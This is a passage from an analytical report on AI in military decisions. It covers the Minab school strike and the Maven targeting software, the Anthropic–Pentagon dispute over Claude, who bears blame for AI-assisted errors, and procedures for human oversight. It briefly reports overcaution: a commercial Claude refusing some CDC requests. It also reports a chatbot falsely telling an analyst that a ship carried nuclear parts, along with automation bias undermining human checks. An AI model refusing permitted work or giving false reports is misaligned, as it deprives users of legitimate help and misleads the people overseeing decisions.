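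Senior officers may also have known about the wider problem. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had received repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence on Iran. If this is right, a lost note is only part of the explanation.

On 18 September, Bloomberg published the fullest account of AI's part in the mistake, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises that account. The officials blamed bad intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on Maven. Some users at Central Command expected the software to flag stale or contradictory records, but it is unclear why. Staff entered the Minab site along with other candidates, and Maven recommended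 it for the first day. Work on the target list that had once taken hours took minutes.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. Zhang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Across the Defense Department, the number of people doing this work had fallen by about 90%, to fewer than 20. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

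Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven.

Albergotti's and Bloomberg's accounts conflict less than their headlines do. The record was wrong before anyone entered it into Maven, and officials cited by Bloomberg add that some staff checked less carefully because they thought the software was checking too. This is an error of omission caused by automation bias. However, nobody has shown publicly that the people who handled this site checked less carefully for that reason, so the mistake could have had another cause.

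The language model's contribution is even less clear. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers find points of interest. Both accounts could describe the same process, in which a model proposes sites and an officer adds them to a list. Neither establishes that Claude processed the Minab record.

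Two of the reported failures are the kind that integrators exist to prevent. The analyst's tool was not connected to the target database, and users had a false belief about what Maven checks. A sentence in their training saying that the system does not flag out-of-date records could have corrected that belief. This makes Minab a better example for Müller and colleagues' argument than Midway or the Yemen chat. But an integrator could not have restored the lost posts or slowed the opening attack, and it is not known whether someone warned the users and they forgot or ignored the warning.

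David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). He may well be right, but a human in the loop helps only if that person receives information that could change the decision, and a commander who relied on a record labelled "military" would have had no reason to refuse.

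### Mistake or war crime

In its report, published the day before Bloomberg's article, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The experts concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base. US forces had a duty to verify the target, and the experts found that their failure to do so "went beyond mere negligence" because they acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

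The report is not legally binding. The White House dismissed it, and the State Department said that it gave the findings no credibility.

The mission and the US officials who spoke of human error disagree mainly about what US forces knew. CNN's account partly supports the mission, because officers who ignore warnings about old data knowingly take a risk. But those warnings were about target data in general, and the only known note about this building apparently never reached the planners. Human Rights Watch (2026) makes an argument that does not depend on what US forces knew. It argues that the United States broke the laws of war even if nobody meant to hit a school, because it did not take all feasible precautions.

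The Pentagon's findings might settle some of these points. Cooper assigned the inquiry to an officer from outside Central Command. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that this officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since.

### How much time a reviewer has

A simple calculation shows how the pace of an air campaign limits checking. Suppose that 20 people are on duty at every hour of the day. Together they have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes of working time a day to divide among the targets. With 2,000 people on duty, there is a hundred times as much:

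| Targets a day | Time per target, 20 people | Time per target, 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 340, the average in Iran | 85 minutes | 141 hours |
| 1,000, as on the first day | 29 minutes | 48 hours |
| 5,000 | Under 6 minutes | 9.6 hours |

This time covers everything people do with a target, including choosing the weapon. If two reviewers must examine each target separately, each has at most half of it. If the team has only 20 members in total, working 12-hour shifts, the figures in the middle column also halve.

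The last row is hypothetical. US forces had struck 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so reaching that number took well over a week.

The table shows that if the number of targets grows and the staff does not, the time to review each target shrinks in proportion, however fast the software is. It does not estimate how long anyone spent on the Minab site. The actual number of reviewers is not public and was probably higher than 20, since the two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the regional headquarters. Many of the targets had also been on file for years before the war.

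Lack of time does not fully explain the Minab strike. The school was marked on Google Maps, so a reviewer could have found it in less than six minutes if the procedure had required checking an ordinary map. Staff could also have checked the targets before the war. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours. The ten people who used to work on civilian harm at Central Command could have finished in just over a week, while the one who remained would have needed about three months.

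Even a very good target list contains some errors. If one record in 1,000 is wrong in a way that endangers civilians, a campaign against 13,000 targets will include about 13 such strikes. Cooper told Congress that he and his staff had spent a weekend reviewing 39 incidents from a press report and had matched only Minab to a US strike. This is weak evidence of a lower error rate, because a weekend is not much time to rule out 38 incidents and the press report was not a complete count.

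### The Pentagon's own choices

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) argues that blaming the technology would be a mistake, because the Pentagon chose the process that failed. She compares Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan that happened before the release of ChatGPT. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people. The other, in 2021, killed ten civilians whom the operators had misidentified, seven of them children. In her view, the operators in both cases interpreted ambiguous information as confirmation that the target was legitimate.

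According to Crootof, the Pentagon already knew how to make such errors less common. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification had caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan, and that as special forces harmed fewer civilians, more of their missions succeeded. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, partly by using AI, and then hired about 166 people to carry it out. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts.

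She acknowledges that bad data in an AI-supported process can produce wrong strikes faster and in greater numbers, and that people may be more confident in them. She also argues that a human in the loop is not a solution by itself. In her view, these risks make the design of the whole process more important, and only the Pentagon can design it. Companies are a poor substitute for the Pentagon in this role. When Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, the Pentagon responded by labelling the model a supply-chain risk.

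Crootof wrote in April, five months before Bloomberg's account of overreliance on Maven. That account largely fits her argument, because people decided to depend on the software, do without most of the civilian-harm staff and hit 1,000 targets in a day. Her suggestion that the staff cuts caused these deaths is less certain. A team of ten might not have received the target list, or might have spent its time on other sites.

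Her argument also gives too little weight to the software's design. Palantir added a check for inconsistent records after the strike, so it could presumably have offered one before. The Pentagon was responsible for asking for one, but a supplier that knows its customers are building lists in minutes can foresee that some will skip the checking. Crootof herself points out that a supplier might not volunteer such a feature because military contractors are protected from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects.

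### Changes in target checking

A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that, since the strike, Palantir had added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The features have reportedly caught some anomalies already. Less is known about what Central Command has changed in its own procedures.

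Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and send anything suspicious to a person for review. This check is cheap and would probably have caught the Minab error. It would help less with sites missing from public maps.

The new features also give users more reason to believe, as some already did, that Maven will detect a bad record. If users check records less as a result, the total number of errors could stay the same. Nobody has published how many bad records the features miss, although Central Command could measure this by planting errors.

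Automatic warnings are of little use unless someone has the skill and time to investigate them, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, sees a shortage of people as well as software. He told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that did not verify its intelligence. He said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs.

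A search for stale records may also miss false claims generated by a language model. Torpey mentions a special operations analyst whose chatbot wrongly reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship. Boarding it could have led to a confrontation with China, so this mistake bore more directly than the Minab strike on the question of whether to use force against another state.

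### Early use of Maven in Syria and Somalia

Albergotti raises the possibility that automation in war could, like self-driving cars, cause some horrific accidents but fewer fatal ones overall. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) looked for signs of such a benefit in Maven's first years and found none.

One of the cases is from the 2019 US raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, Barakat, said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside or why they were there.

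The main analysis concerns Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at an airbase used by US special forces. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told the journalist Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

The number of strikes that Maven aided is still classified, so researchers can compare Somalia before and after December 2017, but they cannot compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, and more frequent strikes would probably harm more civilians even if each was as accurate as before. The loose supervision that Carroll described could also have increased the harm, with or without AI.

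Separating these effects would require comparing civilian harm per strike with and without Maven, under the same rules and in the same period. The Pentagon could provide the missing data on which strikes Maven aided. Until it does, the Somali record is a reason to doubt that early AI targeting made US strikes safer, but it cannot show that AI made them more dangerous.

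## Who can overrule integrators, and who answers for the decision

Integrators may understand a system better than anyone else in the ministry, but a minister can ignore them, and a supplier or a president can take the system away. Officials can also cut integrators' jobs without needing their consent, as they did when they reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. If a government then goes to war on bad advice, the integrators may be the easiest people to blame.

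### A handful of powerful users

An integrator who works on advice about war has very few users, nearly all of whom outrank the integrator. Müller and colleagues note that ministers and generals can reverse an integrator's decisions and can dismiss one who works as an outside consultant. These users can also bypass the official system. One US official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) pays for Claude privately and does in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. Another has told staff not to come into the office with any product they have not run through AI at least once. An analyst working for that official would find it awkward to report that the AI had made the product worse.

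Müller and colleagues cite the US Congress's purchase of Abrams tanks that the Army did not want to show that political will can defeat expertise. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 is a closer parallel, because the Army's leaders were not junior engineers and they lost an open argument about money. The night before the shuttle's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F because cold could stiffen the rubber seals. NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

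Those engineers spoke up, but Müller and colleagues also expect "employee silence", in which integrators keep their worries to themselves. They cite no study of it, though research from other workplaces suggests that it is common. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study, and 34 of them had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. Their most common fears were being seen as negative and damaging relationships they valued. In a survey Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote published in 2012, 1,751 crew members at a European airline said they spoke up in only about half the situations where they thought it necessary. First officers stayed silent more often than captains.

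Both studies rely on what people remembered and reported about themselves, and neither involved AI or a defence ministry. An integrator who says nothing about a faulty warning system also faces less personal risk than a first officer who says nothing, because the first officer is on the aircraft and the integrator will probably be far from the fighting.

Müller and colleagues want governments to treat integration as a safety-critical job, with the status and contract terms to match. This could protect an integrator who gives a minister an unwelcome warning, but the minister would not have to act on the warning.

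### The influence of scarce expertise

Integrators can also have too much influence. Müller and colleagues note that a government cannot introduce a system properly without them, which gives them bargaining power, and leave open whether integrators should use it to change how a state decides on war. Integrators can also affect these decisions without using that power. For example, an unelected integrator who sets the threshold for an alarm decides how often a prime minister hears that an attack may be coming.

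No publicly known case shows an integrator steering a government towards or away from war through an AI system, but the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes shows how technical specialists can affect a decision about war. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of the tubes. A CIA analyst with experience of uranium centrifuges argued that Iraq wanted them for enriching uranium. Among the few people in government who could check the engineering were centrifuge experts at the Energy Department, who thought the tubes suited artillery rockets. The intelligence estimate of October 2002 adopted the CIA's view and recorded the dissent. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the tubes to the UN Security Council in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion. Inspectors later concluded that the tubes had been for rockets.

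A few specialists therefore contributed to the case for war, but those with the deepest knowledge lost the argument. Senior officials already believed that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes. Expertise seems to have influenced them most when it supported what they expected, which suggests that an integrator will find it easier to encourage a leader than to restrain one.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

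Suppliers have a different kind of power, because they write the terms on which a government may use their models. In 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude after a disagreement over such terms.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By February 2026 it was the only model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to accept "all lawful uses" of its models, and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

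Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. He said the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that the law already limits what it may do and that a contractor should not add further limits. Officials told Axios that the military could not argue over individual uses with a company. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to request an exception. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The Pentagon also claimed that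 an Anthropic executive had raised concerns about Claude's use in the US raid to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied that the executive had done so.

The Pentagon and its supplier each had a reasonable point. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but not a company's chief executive. But a supplier knows its product's faults and may refuse to sell it for a purpose it considers unsafe. The Pentagon could have respected both principles by ending the contract and buying from someone else, but it went much further.

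On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept his terms. Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Neither of the company's two restrictions concerned advice on whether to go to war. But the president ordered the attack on Iran on the afternoon of the 27th, so military staff began the war with a model they had just been told to phase out.

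Pentagon staff kept using Claude after the ban, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Staff and contractors had used Anthropic's programming tool to build prompts and automated workflows for the Maven Smart System, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Some employees went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

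One official said staff complied with the presidential order because "no one wants to end their career over this". Other specialists used their control of the technical work to delay carrying it out, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement. These are only a handful of anonymous accounts, but they come from people in roughly the integrator's position.

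Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions under different laws. In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. She did not question the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers. The Pentagon said the designation still stood (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the parallel designation, finding "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

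On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

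The judges differed partly over opacity. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at a hearing, one of the two judges who later formed the majority called the model "a fundamental black box" and the other said it was still unpredictable. The Pentagon had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, so opacity alone cannot explain why the government replaced Claude with other language models. The remaining reason is that the government did not trust the company, and the courts disagree about whether that was enough.

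### When other people can change or remove the system

The California record contains no evidence that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, which the Pentagon feared it might do. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the military's systems, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model does not change until someone installs a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. The restrictions on use existed only in the contract.

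A ministry that uses a supplier's ordinary commercial service has less protection. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. An integrator therefore needs to find out where the model runs and who can replace it. Even a government that holds its own copy depends on the supplier for the next version, and a model that nobody updates becomes increasingly out of date.

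In this case, though, the government itself withdrew the system, and the integrators could not have prevented this, however good their test results were. The Pentagon's internal 180-day deadline, set on 5 March, ran out on 1 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Maven had moved "months ago", much sooner than Saunders's estimate for certification would suggest. The public record does not show whether the Pentagon found a quicker way to certify the new models or checked them less thoroughly.

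Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Suppose an integrator has found that the old model recommends force more often when a request includes a deadline, and has taught the staff to leave deadlines out. The new model may not have this weakness but may give too much weight to the first report in a file. The staff would keep leaving out deadlines unnecessarily and miss the new problem. In a war, they might have to learn the new model's weaknesses while it was already helping to choose targets.

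Michael described a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they depended on one supplier (Fortune, 2026), and in September he called that dependence a mistake regardless of the dispute. He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster, but he had led the campaign to remove Claude and so had a strong incentive to say this.

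A second model is a sensible precaution for a ministry too. The integrator can reuse the same test scenarios, but must record each model's faults separately. Staff also need regular practice with both models, which the integrator must provide, because a spare that nobody has used since it was installed would be little help in a crisis.

### Many contributors and no obvious culprit

If a government starts an unjust war on an AI system's advice, nobody can punish the software or expect it to make amends. In a 2024 article, *Before algorithmic Armageddon*, Toni Erskine warns of "misplaced responsibility", the mistake of treating such a system as though it could bear responsibility for a decision. She worries mainly that leaders who feel the machine made the choice may feel less answerable for it, and so less reluctant to fight.

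Another reason the people involved are hard to hold responsible is that so many of them contribute to the decision. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. In the invented case of the hostile neighbour, a developer trained the model on old exercises, an integrator accepted a test with too few scenarios, an analyst missed a repeated source, a staff officer left out the doubts, and a minister ordered the strike. Each did something slightly wrong, but only the minister's error would have started a war by itself.

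Sharing a task can also make each person less careful. If five people check a warning independently and each has a 50% chance of noticing a fault, the fault gets past all of them about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If each is less careful because four others are checking, and the chance of noticing falls to 20%, the fault gets past all of them about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), or about ten times as often. Each of the five can then truthfully say that the other four missed it too.

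An inquiry under pressure to name somebody may then blame the person nearest the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. Early accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, although the designers had connected the light to the command to close the valve, not to the valve itself.

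A later case fits the pattern. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but Uber had given her the tedious job of monitoring a car when she seldom had to take over.

An integrator would be a convenient crumple zone for a government because the integrator signed the test report, has little political support and may have left when the contract ended. But Elish's argument rests on a few case histories, which do not show how often this happens. After the Minab strike, officials and commentators blamed record-keepers, Maven's users and the Pentagon's leaders, and no single junior employee has become the public culprit. A leader who orders a war is also far more visible than the managers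 of a nuclear plant, so blame may be harder to shift onto someone lower down.

Mitja Sienknecht, one of Müller's co-authors, wants to establish who is responsible before anything goes wrong. By "proxy responsibility" she means that someone takes responsibility for the output of an agent that cannot bear responsibility itself, much as an owner answers for a dog. For decisions on the resort to force, she proposes an AI oversight body to make this responsibility a permanent part of the institution.

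Such a body would make it harder to blame the machine or pick a scapegoat afterwards, because everyone would know in advance who had vouched for the system. But the body could itself become a crumple zone if a minister can install a model without its approval, because it would then answer for a choice it did not make. Its members would need to see the test results and logs, some of which intelligence agencies and suppliers will want to keep secret. The body should answer only for the system, because taking responsibility for the war as well would give the leader another way to avoid that responsibility.

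### Responsibility without the power to stop a system

People normally blame someone only for what that person could foresee and influence. By this standard, an integrator who cannot stop a system is still responsible for some things. Suppose three integrators each work on a warning system with a serious fault:

- One finds the fault and reports it in writing, and the minister keeps the system running. Responsibility for its continued use passes to the minister.
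- Another finds the fault and says nothing. This integrator is to blame for the silence, though less so if the ministry dismissed the last person who complained.
- The third never finds it, because the supplier hid the relevant data. The supplier bears most of the blame, along with whoever bought a system on those terms.

An integrator who has no power to stop the system can fairly answer for the quality of the tests and the honesty of the warnings, but not for the system's continued use or for the war. Strict liability, which a government might defend as a way to make integrators more careful, would more likely make them defensive. Integrators who will be blamed for any failure have good reason to attach a warning to every output, and leaders soon stop reading the warnings.

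Giving integrators the power to stop a system would make it fairer to hold them responsible, but it would also bring back the problem of unelected influence. Hegseth's complaint about a company having a veto could apply equally to an integrator. However, if an integrator withdraws a model that recommends strikes, the prime minister can still order one based on other advice.

The difference is smaller for a system that detects missile launches, because nothing else may be quick enough to replace it. An integrator could also misuse the power to suspend a system by finding faults only in recommendations they dislike. A government could reduce both dangers by agreeing before a crisis which faults justify a suspension, and by letting the leader reverse a suspension in writing. The leader would then be clearly responsible for relying on the system.

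### When a state is responsible for an AI error

Under international law, responsibility starts with the state, so it can be established without identifying the person who made the mistake. In the policy report compiled by Erskine, Ashley Deeks considers errors caused by poor training, poisoned data, or two states' systems reacting to each other in unintended ways. In her view, force used in error is probably unlawful unless the mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, or there was a circumstance precluding wrongfulness, which is a recognised excuse such as the other state's consent. She describes the law in this area as still nascent.

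Suppose the government in the invented case bombs its neighbour's air bases and tells the UN Security Council that it acted in self-defence against an attack that was about to begin. (Many states accept that self-defence can start this early, but others do not.) It then emerges that the neighbour's troops were on their annual exercise. On Deeks's account, a lawyer could work through the case like this:

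1. *Whose act was it?* The air force is an organ of the state, so the strike is the state's act. It makes no difference that the error began in a supplier's software. The government may be able to sue the supplier, but that is a separate matter between the two of them.
2. *Was there a right to self-defence?* No attack was coming, so the claim fails on the facts. The strike broke the UN Charter's ban on force unless an exception applies.
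3. *Was the mistake honest?* The leaders must really have believed the warning. If they had already decided to attack and used it as a pretext, the exception is not available.
4. *Was it objectively reasonable?* This depends on what a careful government would have done. If staff had tested the system, protected it against tampering and confirmed the warning with independent sources, and a third country had deceived all of them, the government would have a good argument. If the recommendation had changed with the order of the reports and nobody had looked up the date of the exercise, it would have a very poor one.

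The integrator's records matter most at the fourth step. A written warning that the minister ignored would be strong evidence that the mistake was unreasonable. Some leaders might therefore prefer not to receive such warnings, but a government that avoids learning about its system's faults can hardly claim to have been careful.

The exception is open to dispute. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice considered US attacks on Iranian platforms in 1987 and 1988, which the United States justified as self-defence. The court did not find enough evidence that Iran was responsible for the earlier attacks on ships, and it described the requirement of necessity as "strict and objective". On a strict reading of that judgment, an innocent neighbour's rights do not depend on how careful the attacker was, so even the careful government broke the law. Deeks recommends that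 Australia and its allies say publicly what standard of care they think applies, since states help make international law by what they say and do.

A state that breaks international law must stop and make full reparation. Müller and colleagues advise governments to have a restitution policy ready in case their AI system contributes to an unjustified attack. States often pay without admitting fault. The United States said that the USS Vincennes had fired on Iran Air Flight 655 in self-defence, and in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability. The attacked state may also respond long before any court does. Deeks warns that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, and advises states not to replace people with AI systems unless the systems are more accurate.

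Individuals can be tried for starting a war, but an integrator almost certainly would not be. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, limits the crime of aggression to people in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action, which places the heaviest responsibility on those who decide. But the United States, Russia and China have not joined the court, and no international court has convicted anyone of starting a war since the trials that followed the Second World War.

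## Procedures and rules for keeping humans in charge

Courts rarely punish anyone for starting a war, so protection against a bad decision has to come mostly from how a government handles advice beforehand. The usual promise is to keep a human in the loop, so that a system's output has no effect until a person acts on it. But this requirement is met even if an officer approves every output without question. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) describe a similar problem in AI-supported targeting, where they argue that automation bias, opacity and the incentives of the people involved undermine the human oversight that formally exists.

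Lawmakers can make this worse. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses but overlook the new weaknesses that the combination creates. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

### Three kinds of human in the loop

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify human-AI arrangements by what the person's answer can change. They treat the person as the oracle in an *oracle machine*, a term from computability theory (the study of what programs can compute) for a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source, the oracle, and continue with the answer. A question is a *real query* only if different answers leave different results possible. The power to halt the program does not count,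 because halting produces no result.

Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the three types with a car's route planner. Military systems offer equivalents:

- **Trivial monitoring** involves no real queries. The person can stop the machine but cannot alter its result. A Patriot missile battery in automatic mode works like this, since it fires unless the crew intervenes. So does a screen that offers an officer one target to approve or reject.
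- **Endpoint action** involves one real query, at the end. An officer who picks one of several attacks proposed by the Maven Smart System is in this position.
- **Involved interaction** involves repeated real queries, with no limit set in advance. In the Fort Leavenworth experiment, officers sketched a plan, the software turned it into a schedule, and the officers revised it.

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction for safety. Each query gives the person a glimpse of what the machine is doing, so one large black box becomes several smaller ones. The person can also add information or rule out a factor before it affects the result. But this involvement makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused a mistake, even with a full record. They call this trade-off between explaining a result and assigning responsibility unavoidable, which may be too strong because they argue for it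 without measuring it. Trivial monitoring makes responsibility clear, but that is of little use if the responsible person could only say yes or no.

Answering twenty yes-or-no questions is mathematically equivalent to making one choice from a list of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, options. The equivalence does not account for how much a tired officer would have to read, and a person can answer twenty questions but cannot read a list that long.

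An arrangement can also change type without anyone redesigning it. In 2023 the European Court of Justice treated credit scores produced by the German company SCHUFA as automated decisions in themselves where lenders relied heavily on them, even though the lenders formally made the decisions. Similarly, a minister who always accepts the software's top option has moved from endpoint action to trivial monitoring.

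Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. They developed the list from ethics consultations with start-ups and compared it with earlier research. The 2018 Uber crash involved all five. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but warned its safety driver only 0.2 seconds before. People take about that long to react, so even an attentive driver could not have acted on the warning.

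They expect fatigue and lack of courage to matter most in trivial monitoring, and a confusing display to matter most in endpoint action. Failures can be harder to notice in involved interaction, because many small exchanges may hardly change the result. No study has compared how often the three types fail in a military headquarters. An integrator can still use the classification to ask what would change if the leader gave another answer.

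### Seven working procedures

Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* recommends layers of technical and legal safeguards throughout a system's life. The seven procedures below apply when advice is about to reach a decision-maker. Most of the evidence for them comes from settings other than decisions about war.

An analyst writes down an assessment and a probability before seeing the system's output, so that the machine's answer cannot become the starting point for the analyst's own judgement. This takes perhaps half an hour.

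Experiments support the procedure, but it may replace some automation bias with algorithm aversion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) had 199 people use AI advice to make decisions about the nutritional content of meals. Designs that made people think for themselves, for example by asking for their own answer first, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. In *Who Goes First?*, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong.

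*Independent verification* means that people who have not seen the system's conclusion check the facts against sources the system does not use. This catches faults in the system's input, which rereading its output would not reveal. On 9 November 1979, screens at the US air-defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, and these had detected nothing. A training scenario had got into the live warning system. Verification takes time and requires a second set of sources, which a small state may not have for a closed country. It also works better for detecting missiles than for judging intentions.

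A standing challenge team argues against the prevailing assessment, including assumptions that the analysts and the software share. Yee-Kuang Heng has proposed a team of this kind for Australia, and the UK Ministry of Defence has had an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge since 2022. Such a team adds salary costs, and its objections reduce goodwill somewhat.

Challenge teams have a mixed record, and can push a government towards war as well as away from it. In 1976 the CIA let outside experts, known as Team B, reassess its intelligence on Soviet forces. They argued that the agency had underestimated the threat, and the agency's next estimate was gloomier. Several of Team B's claims later proved exaggerated, including its forecast of how many bombers the Soviet Union would build. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Pentagon office produced alternative assessments that overstated Iraq's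 links with al-Qaeda. A challenge team should argue against the software's conclusion whether that conclusion supports using force or not, and should not report to an official who already favours one side.

*Logs of inputs and outputs.* Staff keep every request, document, instruction and answer, and record which version of the model produced each answer. This helps them discover a changed setting during a crisis and reconstruct the advice afterwards. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department centre in Hawaii, distinguishes this traceability from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. A log can prevent mistakes only if someone reads it. It is also a security risk, because a complete record of a prime minister's questions would be very valuable to a spy. In Erskine's policy report, Ashley Deeks recommends that states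 review AI errors openly, using inquiries into civilian casualties as a model. The delay in publishing the Minab inquiry shows how easily a government can withhold such a review.

*Limits on permitted uses.* A government decides in peacetime what an AI system's output may be used for. It might allow an AI warning to prompt a search for more intelligence, but not to justify an attack. This stops staff from using a system for a task that nobody tested it for, but it also means they must sometimes ignore correct advice. There is little evidence that such limits last. Project Maven began as a way to search drone footage, and within nine years its software was recommending targets and weapons.

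A *minimum review time* bars staff from acting on certain recommendations until a set period has passed. This prevents a deadline in the software's output from becoming the government's deadline. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) warns that AI changes what armed forces regard as a reasonable delay as they get used to it, so it makes sense to fix the period before a crisis. One design that Buçinca and colleagues tested made people wait for the AI's answer, but the wait lasted seconds and the task was about nutrition, so the result is weak evidence for a day's delay in a war. A waiting period is also useless if nobody checks the recommendation during it.

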